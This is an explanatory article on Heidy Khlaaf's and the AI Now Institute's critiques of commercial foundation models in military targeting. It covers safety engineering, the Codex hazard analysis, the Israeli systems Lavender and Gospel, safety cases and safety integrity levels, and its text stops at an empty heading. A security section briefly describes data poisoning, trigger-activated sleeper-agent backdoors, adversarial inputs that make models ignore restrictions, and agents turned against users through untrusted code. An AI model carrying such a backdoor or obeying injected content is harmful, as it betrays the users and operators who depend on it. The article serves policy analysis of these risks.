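# Heidy Khlaaf and the AI Now Institute on foundation models in military use, 2024 to 2026

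## Before October 2024: safety engineering, AI Now and the first military uses of commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Since October 2024 she and her colleagues have argued that commercial foundation models are unfit for military intelligence and targeting. Developers train foundation models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, on very broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. Khlaaf and her colleagues also argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with weaker methods under the same names. They have made most of their case in three publications: *Mind the Gap* (October 2024), which Khlaaf wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker; *Safety Co-Option and Compromised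 National Security* (April 2025); and *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (July 2026), a joint report with Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm in war.

### An engineer at a policy institute

Before working on AI, Khlaaf worked on the safety of systems whose failure can kill people. She took her doctorate at University College London in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. By 2019 she was a consultant at the firm Adelard, where she worked on the safety of nuclear plants, avionics, medical devices and autonomous vehicles and helped to write standards (GitHub, *Leader spotlight*, 2019). She told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that her work before OpenAI had also included defence.

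Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the introduction to *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, an interview with The Verge that AI Now excerpted. She then became an engineering director at Trail of Bits, a security company, where she led the AI assurance team. She still held that post in January 2024 and joined AI Now later that year.

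Whittaker and the researcher Kate Crawford founded AI Now in November 2017, according to Wikipedia's *AI Now Institute*, and it became known for its annual reports on the social implications of AI. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, appointed Whittaker, Myers West and their colleague Amba Kak to its policy planning office, according to the watchdog site InfluenceWatch. Myers West was AI Now's managing director in early 2024 and now runs it jointly with Kak. Whittaker had moved to Signal, the encrypted messaging service, before *Mind the Gap* appeared. Two technology-policy specialists and one engineer, Khlaaf, wrote the paper. The engineering argument is mostly Khlaaf's, and she had been developing it for several years.

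### What a safety engineer does

A reactor trip, for example, is the automatic shutdown that drops control rods into a nuclear core when something goes wrong. The engineer starts by defining the use, which is that the trip in this plant must stop the reactor when the coolant gets too hot. Then she lists the hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. The trip might not act, a sensor might drift and read low, or the trip might act when nothing is wrong, and a sudden shutdown strains the plant. For each hazard she estimates the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and she sets a failure rate that everyone can accept, such as one failure in ten thousand demands.

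After that the system has to pass verification and validation. In verification, engineers check that the system meets its specification, for example that the rods drop within two seconds of the coolant reaching a certain temperature. In validation, they check that it works for its purpose in its real surroundings. A system can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance if the specified temperature is one at which the fuel has already begun to melt.

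All of this holds for one system in one setting. If the operator moves the trip to a different reactor, much of the work has to be redone.

### From Codex to a general objection

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) tried this approach on Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Khlaaf's four co-authors all worked at OpenAI. A risk assessment requires knowing what a system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew that about large language models, so the team had to test Codex's capabilities before assessing its risks. Codex coped with tasks involving two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It failed every task that required several processes to run at once and stay synchronised.

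The team then adapted a risk scale from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. Each hazard gets a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor), and a letter for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The operator has to stop at once if a hazard is rated 1A, while a 4E risk doesn't need a review. The team assigned the letters largely by judgement because it had few failure statistics.

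One of the team's sample hazards is that states or other groups use Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems more easily, and that civilians and soldiers die as a result. The team rated it 1E, or catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only small, tightly specified tasks. It rated biased code and buggy code worse, at 2B, which on this scale means stopping to fix the problem immediately.

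The weapons rating depended entirely on Codex's limitations at the time, and the team warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. Today's models write far larger programs, so the likelihood rating of E no longer holds. The entry also shows how rough the method was. The team moved the hazard from 1E to 3E on the basis of controls such as limits on the number of requests. This lowered the severity rating, although a limit on requests can at best make a catastrophe less likely, not less severe.

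Khlaaf herself found a different fault in the framework. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), published at Trail of Bits, she wrote that the Codex paper left it unclear how to carry out such an assessment across many applications. She proposed borrowing a method from engineers of self-driving cars, who write down an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should work properly, and assess the risks inside it. A car that is safe on a clear motorway may not be safe in a city or in bad weather. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for every use. A company that wants to use one general-purpose model in ten lines of work therefore needs ten risk assessments.

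Even then Khlaaf saw two obstacles. First, engineers struggle to set a tolerable failure rate for a machine-learning model, because it fails in new and unpredictable ways that they cannot count as they count worn-out relays. Second, most of the techniques that give them confidence in ordinary software, such as formal proof and exhaustive testing, do not apply to these models. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so engineers can learn little about its behaviour by inspecting the design.

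The later military argument is based on this, which supports the claim that nobody has shown these models to be safe enough for a critical use. That is a weaker claim than saying they are dangerous. The difference hardly matters in a nuclear plant, where whoever wants to install equipment must first prove it is safe. It is less obvious that armies should follow the same rule. A commander may compare an unproven tool with tired analysts and a fast-moving enemy, and no fixed failure rate settles that comparison.

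### Two meanings of "safety"

AI companies mostly use the word "safety" differently. Their safety teams work on alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match human values), misuse (stopping customers from getting help with cyberattacks, for example) and dangerous capabilities, especially whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Suppose a company offers a model that identifies missile launchers in satellite photographs. A safety team of this kind might check that the model refuses to explain nerve agents and does not deceive its users. A safety engineer would want to know how often the model mistakes a bus for a launcher in the region where it will be used, including through haze, and what the consequences of that mistake would be. The model could pass all of the safety team's tests and still make enough of these mistakes to be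 useless or lethal.

In the 2023 paper, Khlaaf argued that alignment is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what the makers or users want. She described safety as the absence of harm to others, including harm that arises because the system did exactly what its makers wanted. Confusing the two, she wrote, had allowed developers to "abdicate safety". The paper also contains an early version of the charge that AI developers borrow established terms for different practices. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf thought was closer to ordinary stress testing. She warned that borrowed terms could give customers a false sense of assurance.

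An alignment researcher could fairly reply that a model that does not do what its makers intend is a hazard by any definition. Khlaaf's own work allows for this, since the Codex paper lists alignment among its sources of hazard. The two papers are consistent if we read them to mean that a misaligned model is a hazard but that alignment alone does not make a model safe. That seems right, and it is a more careful position than the one she has sometimes taken in interviews. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said that AI companies are not concerned with the everyday risks their models pose to human lives. The Codex paper is evidence against such an unqualified claim, at least for OpenAI in 2021, whose staff helped her rate biased and buggy code as urgent problems.

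### Targets, recommendations and decisions

The military uses in dispute include ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), the work of finding, watching and identifying targets. Khlaaf and colleagues give the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can also attack, as one example. ISTAR makes up the early stages of a kill chain, which is the whole sequence of steps from gathering data to striking a target and assessing the result.

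A decision support system is software that recommends things such as targets, while a person formally decides. It may draw on satellite images, intercepted calls and social media posts. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without that human decision. AI Now's arguments are mostly about decision support, although most public argument is about autonomous weapons.

Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that she finds the distinction "pretty superficial in practice". People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which researchers call automation bias, and a person who approves everything adds little. But human checking did work in one case she described in the same interview. The Israeli military was using a language model to translate intercepted Arabic in Gaza, and the model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target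 list. Somebody caught the mistake, although one catch doesn't show how many errors got through.

### How commercial models reached the military

The Pentagon began to organise its work on generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, on 10 August 2023, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study it. Under a Department of Defense memorandum of the same date, the task force was to develop, evaluate and monitor such tools across the department. That November, Hicks said that most available tools were not yet "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles".

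Microsoft was already pitching OpenAI's products to the US military in October 2023, when it presented possible uses for them at a Space Force training seminar in Los Angeles. On one slide, it proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate artillery fire, air strikes and troop movements. Presumably the software would learn to recognise real tanks or runways from thousands of artificial ones. The Intercept made the slide public on 10 April 2024 in *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*. Microsoft replied that it had pitched the idea but had not begun any such work. OpenAI said that it had played no part in the pitch and had sold no tools to the Department of Defense.

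At the time of the seminar, OpenAI's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" uses. But Microsoft told The Intercept that its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract, so the ban could be avoided even before OpenAI removed it.

Khlaaf objected to the DALL-E idea on grounds of accuracy. She told The Intercept that models get worse each time their makers train them further on AI-generated material, and that a generator that could not draw the right number of fingers could not be relied on to depict a real battlefield. The point about fingers is now out of date, and the one about training is too sweeping, since developers of vision systems have long used simulated scenes with some success. Her underlying complaint, that Microsoft's slide offered no evidence that the images would resemble the places where the software would have to work,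 holds up better. Validating that resemblance requires tests on real imagery.

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses on 10 January 2024, in an unannounced general rewrite of its policy page. The new text still forbade customers to harm people or to "develop or use weapons". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later. According to Army Technology, OpenAI said it made the change because it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work.

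That reasonably explains an exception, but not why OpenAI needed to remove the whole category. Khlaaf, then at Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had moved from a rule about safety to a rule about legality, and that much warfare is lawful. She added that the bias and inaccuracy of language models "can only lead to imprecise and biased operations" and more civilian casualties. This forecast went beyond her evidence, because the effect depends on the task and the uses then visible in the United States were mostly paperwork.

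By autumn the market had grown. Khlaaf and colleagues pointed to Primer Technologies, a contractor that advertised automatic targeting reports compiled from public sources, and to Scale AI, which had pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. On 17 October 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* described OpenAI as increasingly eager for military customers. These advertisements and sales efforts do not establish that any American unit was choosing targets with a foundation model.

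The best evidence of large-scale wartime use came from Israel, though it became public only later. In a story carried by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press reported from internal company data that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The data that the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled between then and July 2024. Use on this scale was more than a trial, but the figures do not separate work on targets from routine office work.

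Task Force Lima finished its work two months after *Mind the Gap* appeared. The Department of Defense's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (December 2024) listed fabricated answers, a lack of explainability, security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems with generative AI, and said leaders should deploy it only where it was well suited. Most of this was consistent with Khlaaf's views. But the task force also recommended more pilot projects, using commercial models wherever those were adequate, and it described the department's hardware-centred procurement rules as an obstacle to testing and buying generative AI quickly, whereas safety engineers rely on slow, cautious procurement for much of the protection against unsafe systems.

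## October 2024: "Mind the Gap" on personal data, targeting and security

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argued that US policy focused on the wrong military danger. Officials had designed their rules around the fear that a foundation model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The rules did not address intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), where armies were already using AI to pick people and buildings to attack. They also argued that personal data inside commercial models can help an adversary find targets, and that these models give attackers new ways into military systems. They concluded that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial models.

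### Compute thresholds and model weights

The main American rule at the time was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Under it, developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the strongest open models of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

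6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out that almost no existing model exceeded it, so the reporting duty did not cover the models armies were using. They added that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less compute. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expressed similar doubts about the threshold, although it wanted more military use of these models.

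The officials who drafted the order could answer that its threshold covered few models in 2024 because they wanted early notice of models stronger than any that existed. That is a reasonable defence of the threshold as a warning of future weapons risks, but it doesn't apply to targeting, because sorting intercepted messages never required a model that strong.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal reporting duty. California used the same figure, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model in a law it passed later that year.

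The other popular control was to restrict the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify it. Khlaaf and colleagues called this futile, because outsiders can attack a closed model through its public interface. In model extraction, for example, an attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to train an imitation, which reveals how the model behaves, though not necessarily its weights. Evidence of such attacks has grown. In September 2026 Anthropic described an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy the capabilities of one of its models, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

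"Futile" is still too strong. Khlaaf and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered only a single layer of commercial models. An adversary who has to run a large covert campaign to get an imitation is also worse off than one who can download the original.

### Is the biological risk still hypothetical?

Khlaaf and colleagues repeatedly called CBRN risk "hypothetical", a view that had some support in October 2024. CSIS noted that in recent exercises on planning biological attacks, teams with a language model did about as well as teams without one.

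The best experiment since then, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Only 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to have detected a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

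Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that one cause of the result was the models' frequent bad advice. Many readers had taken the result to mean that laboratory work depends on skills that no chatbot can teach. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

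Models already help a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a hard virology test where experts average roughly 22%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to complete one common design task from start to finish. It warned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

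Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but wrote of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance". It had blocked several scientists, one of whom wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended, although they had hidden the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the biological threat but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

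Although an AI-assisted biological attack remains hypothetical, the capability that might assist one is not. The argument in *Mind the Gap* would be better without the word "hypothetical". Governments can regulate targeting because it kills people now, whether or not biological risk is also serious. The newer evidence doesn't justify the compute threshold either, since evaluators obtained it by testing models and people, not by counting operations.

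### Personal data in commercial models

Khlaaf and her colleagues wanted to regulate data instead of compute. They reasoned that AI systems run on ordinary chips and software and differ from other programs in what they learn. Developers train commercial models partly on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, companies that collect and sell records about people. Khlaaf and her colleagues concluded that such models form "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists".

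They named two kinds of attack that can expose the data:

- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set consists of patients at a clinic, a "yes" gives away that someone was a patient there.
- Training-data extraction reveals the record itself, when the model has memorised a passage or picture closely enough to reproduce it.

Personal data is difficult to remove from trained models. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove a record's influence, but Khlaaf and colleagues cited research in which the unlearning update let an attacker reconstruct the deleted record. They concluded that no existing method reliably keeps personal data in these models from contributing to military uses.

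These attacks are real, but extracting some data falls far short of being able to target someone. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which Khlaaf and colleagues cite as evidence of the danger, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, including photographs of individual people. Such attacks recover whatever the model memorised, which is often material that appeared many times in the training set. A targeting officer needs information about a particular person, above all their current location, which a model trained months ago on web pages rarely contains.

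A foreign intelligence service would also have easier options. It could try to buy recent location records from a broker, already sorted by name or device. Khlaaf and her colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that governments can buy data for which they would otherwise need a warrant. A separate US executive order in February 2024 began to restrict such sales to hostile countries. It stayed in force after the change of president, and Justice Department rules under it took effect in April 2025. Khlaaf and her co-authors wanted to extend its restrictions to models trained on the data, but it makes more sense to stop the direct sales first.

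Their most vivid example involves a different danger, in which the model reads personal data that it is given. Someone connected camera glasses to a face-search service, which returned web pages about a stranger, and a language model then worked out the person's name and job from the pages. Models make it easier to go through personal data that somebody already holds, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But removing personal data from training sets, which Khlaaf and colleagues put first among their proposals, would do little to prevent such uses, because the user supplies the data.

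### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy

*Mind the Gap* relies on three Israeli systems used in Gaza as evidence of how militaries can use personal data in war. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the fullest technical account of these systems, drawing on press reports, Israeli officers' publications and data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake.

Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch believes that it uses "positive unlabelled learning", in which an algorithm finds traits shared by people the military already suspects, then searches for those traits among people about whom it has no confirmed information. A person's score might rise because they are in a chat group with a suspect or change phones often, which people in a war zone do for many innocent reasons. Officers choose the score above which someone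 becomes a target, so a lower cut-off produces more names and more mistakes. Gospel produces lists of buildings to attack. Where's Daddy tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

The journalist Yuval Abraham, who exposed Lavender in +972 Magazine, told Democracy Now! that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One source in his report, excerpted in Longreads (2024), said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database"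 for cross-referencing intelligence. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, and Human Rights Watch (2026) says that only some of the Israeli tools it has studied use AI.

None of the three is a foundation model, and Khlaaf and colleagues say so twice. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, the main press report on the paper, wrongly described Lavender and Where's Daddy as foundation models.

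Israeli officers under pressure accepted Lavender's statistical guesses about strangers in Gaza with hardly any checking, and officers might do the same with a language model's guesses. Lavender's error rate cannot be applied to a language model, which would make different mistakes at a different rate. Lavender also used data from Israel's own surveillance of Gaza, not a commercial training set. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine cannot build anything like Lavender partly because it lacks such detailed data on Russia's population. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's main concern, because if commercial models held personal data in a form useful for targeting, Ukraine could get at least some of what it needs from them.

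Four months later, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe, translate and search intercepted communications, then cross-checking the results against its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations. The military answered that its tools produced more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that analysts examined each target independently. Khlaaf called the story the first confirmation that commercial models were being used directly in warfare. The report supports her concern about targeting much better than the Gaza systems do, although the models were again processing data that the military had collected itself.

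### Poisoned data and untraceable labour

The security argument is the most convincing part of the paper. A commercial model has a long supply chain, and Khlaaf and colleagues list several points at which an enemy could interfere. An enemy can poison the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. It can also create what researchers call a "sleeper agent", a model that works normally until a certain trigger activates a hidden behaviour. Once a model is in use, an attacker can feed it inputs designed to make it misjudge what it sees or ignore its restrictions.

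The chain also includes the many workers whom developers pay to label data and rate a model's answers. Developers use the ratings to adjust the model's behaviour, so a worker who rates dishonestly or badly can make the model worse, either in general or on one chosen subject. Debates about human control of weapons usually concern the officer who approves a strike, and Khlaaf and colleagues are right that this focus leaves out these workers.

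Safety engineers deal with such problems through traceability, a documented record of every component, data source and contributor in a system's development. The builder of a missile guidance unit can say who made and tested each part, but nobody can do that for a model trained on billions of web pages and rated by anonymous contractors. The Pentagon's ethical principles call for traceability, but Defense One noted that they are voluntary. Before Khlaaf and her co-authors raised their doubts, the Navy's chief information officer had said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

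"Mind the Gap" overstates some of the security risks. It says that it is always possible to build attacks that transfer across all existing models, but attacks that work on several models do not prove that. An enemy may also have no way to enter text into a model on a closed military network. But intelligence work gives the enemy a way in, because the model reads material that the enemy wrote. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that attackers could turn popular AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their users when the agents were checking untrusted software for security flaws.

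The argument also does not depend on anyone having poisoned a military model. If armies put the burden of proof on suppliers, as nuclear plants do, a supplier who can't say what data a model was trained on can't meet that burden.

### Separate models for the military

Khlaaf and colleagues ended with five considerations for policymakers:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk.
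2. Require traceability for every military AI system, along with established methods of secure development.
3. Assess whether armies can develop models that do not build on commercial ones, and whether those would be more accurate and better at protecting secrets.
4. Limit the flow of citizens' personal data to adversaries, including through models trained on it.
5. Guard against threats to human rights, for example by limiting what governments may do with data bought from brokers.

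"Mind the Gap" acknowledges that a military-only model would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract its training data by observing its answers. Such extraction could do more damage with a military model, whose training data may be secret. The benefit of separation would be control over the data and the workers.

Meta went against the paper's recommendations within weeks, opening its Llama models to US national security users in November 2024. A news story on the decision, which AI Now excerpted as *Meta says it's making its Llama models available* (2024), cited the paper's warnings about personal data and its call for separate military models.

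In its brief, published before *Mind the Gap*, CSIS argued for open models like Llama. The Pentagon could run them on its own computers without sending secrets to a supplier, inspect them for weaknesses, and hire a different company to maintain them if the first proved expensive or unreliable. These are real advantages over a closed commercial service, but they don't answer the objection about traceability, because having a model's weights doesn't reveal where its training data came from or who rated its answers.

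Israel has tried something close to full separation. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, and OpenAI refused. Existing models also could not handle spoken Arabic dialects, so the unit began training its own on about 100 billion words of Arabic, many of them from intercepted conversations between Palestinians. It was still training the model in late 2024, and its plans for using it were unclear. A model like this may solve the unit's problems with foreign suppliers and unknown data, but it does not protect the people whose conversations it was trained on. One intelligence source said that language technology on this scale let him track human rights activists. For protection, civilians would have to rely on the fifth consideration,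 which is the vaguest of the five.

Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* reported that by March 2026 several American start-ups were selling models made for military work. Smack Technologies, co-founded by a former Marine, had raised $32 million to train models on combat data, and the Army had just announced Project Aria to develop tools for soldiers. The founders said that general-purpose models cannot plan the precise timing of an operation and that they stop working when the enemy cuts the connection to a data centre. These reasons for building military models had little to do with personal data.

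Some of these products are also not separate in the sense that Khlaaf and colleagues meant. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, said that they were making "open-source models usable in classified settings" and not trying to out-train OpenAI. A company that retrains an open model on military data knows what it has added, but the model was still shaped by the original developer's web data and anonymous raters.

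## 2025: the charge that AI companies have redefined safety

*Mind the Gap* left open who should decide how safe a military model has to be. Six months later, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued that AI companies and some AI safety organisations had taken that decision for themselves, partly by giving safety engineers' terms weaker meanings. They called this "safety revisionism".

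### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Their model for doing this properly is Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial reactors. Starr pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how often a complex system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. He held that engineers should measure a risk, while society should decide, through its representatives and regulators, how much of it to accept. He thought that letting experts make that decision was a sign of an autocratic society. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk people will bear, and the risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act.

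Measurement can't settle the matter because people weigh the same harm differently. In Starr's example, one accident disables a single person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. The number of lost days is the same, but many people would consider the first accident worse.

For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his lower design target as 10^-8, "0.1 deaths/yr/million", but 10^-8 works out to 0.01 deaths a year per million people. In the same quotation, he describes the target as a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Risk analysts of his time usually put that risk at about one in a million a year, so he probably meant 10^-8, whoever made the error. In a country of 340 million people, the upper bound allows 34,000 deaths a year and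 the lower target three or four.

Starr was himself a technologist from the nuclear industry, and he went beyond measuring risk when he proposed these bounds. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that he only made a proposal, which others were free to reject. But safety goals took longer to set than their account suggests. The nuclear regulator's goals, which they cite, date from 1983, about 25 years after the first American commercial reactor started up, and regulators licensed plants under other rules throughout that time. An army that waited for a democratically agreed number before using any AI might wait just as long, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on one could take decades.

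### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the reactor trip described earlier, the main claim might be that it fails less than once in ten thousand demands. That claim rests on others about the sensors, the wiring and the control rods, each supported by test records or calculations. Engineers also write "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and try to answer them.

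Khlaaf and Myers West object to how Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework described "a robustness target set based on a safety case". This reverses the correct order, in which the target is set first and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. If a company derives the target from its own safety case, it can choose one that its product already meets.

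Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise "affirmative cases", a term they trace to company frameworks including Anthropic's. In an affirmative case, a developer argues that its models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" or autonomously undermine its safety measures. They point out that nobody has defined "undermine" or "catastrophe" or attached a probability to either, so no evidence could show the claim is true.

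Other researchers had already tried to make such arguments more rigorous. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four ways to argue that an advanced model is safe: it cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is an ordinary safety argument, and Khlaaf's own Codex paper relied on it for the weapons rating. The fourth deserves the suspicion that Khlaaf and Myers West express about "AI advisors", because it lets the kind of system being examined judge the risk.

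Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, who are safety engineers, proposed a safety case in 2025 that covers the whole system and its surroundings as well as the model. Khlaaf and Myers West credited this kind of work with making general arguments easier to check, but complained that it still lacked concrete thresholds. That seems a little harsh, because Khlaaf and Myers West also say that engineers shouldn't supply those thresholds.

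The company frameworks have since become more important. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all tie particular safeguards to each tier of risk, and that early state laws rely on these policies. But the companies can still change them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that the largest developers had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, which got the best grade, a C+, had dropped a safety guarantee for new models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes its explanation that "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. A nuclear plant operator can't accept a higher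 failure rate in its automatic shutdown system because a rival has done so. The weakened commitments are better evidence for Khlaaf and Myers West's charge than any of the disputed definitions.

### What it takes to prove a failure rate

Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of a proper threshold. SILs grade how rarely a safety function may fail when it is needed. The last column of this table adds the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system reaches at least that level.

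| Level | Failures on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

Engineers choose the level based on how much risk society has decided to accept. Suppose a reactor overheats once a year and the public will accept the trip failing to stop it once in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a rate of 0.02%, which falls within SIL 3.

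The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 47,000 if the system fails once. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testing a system on 30,000 satellite photographs of the same three deserts would reveal little about how it performs over a city in the rain. If the supplier updates the model, the testers may have to start again. Engineers of ordinary equipment need fewer trials because they also understand the design, but, as Khlaaf wrote in 2023, that helps much less with a machine-learning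 model.

SILs suit a reactor trip, which sits idle until the reactor has to be shut down and then either works or doesn't. With a system that recommends targets, the hazard is the system's own output rather than another machine. The system can name a civilian or miss a missile launcher, and often nobody finds out which recommendations were wrong, so nobody can count the failures. One source's 10% error rate for Lavender looks like the bottom of SIL 1, but it is a share of the names on a list, not a rate of failures on demand.

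SILs would fit one part of a targeting system much better, the check that compares each proposed target with a list of hospitals and schools. Suppose officers propose 5,000 strikes and 50 of them would hit a protected building. If the list was right, a check that barely met SIL 1 would let five of those 50 through, while a check that barely met SIL 3 would let through about one strike in every twenty such campaigns. Khlaaf and Myers West don't discuss this use of SILs or say what level a targeting system should reach.

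### Red-teaming, benchmarks and capability evaluations

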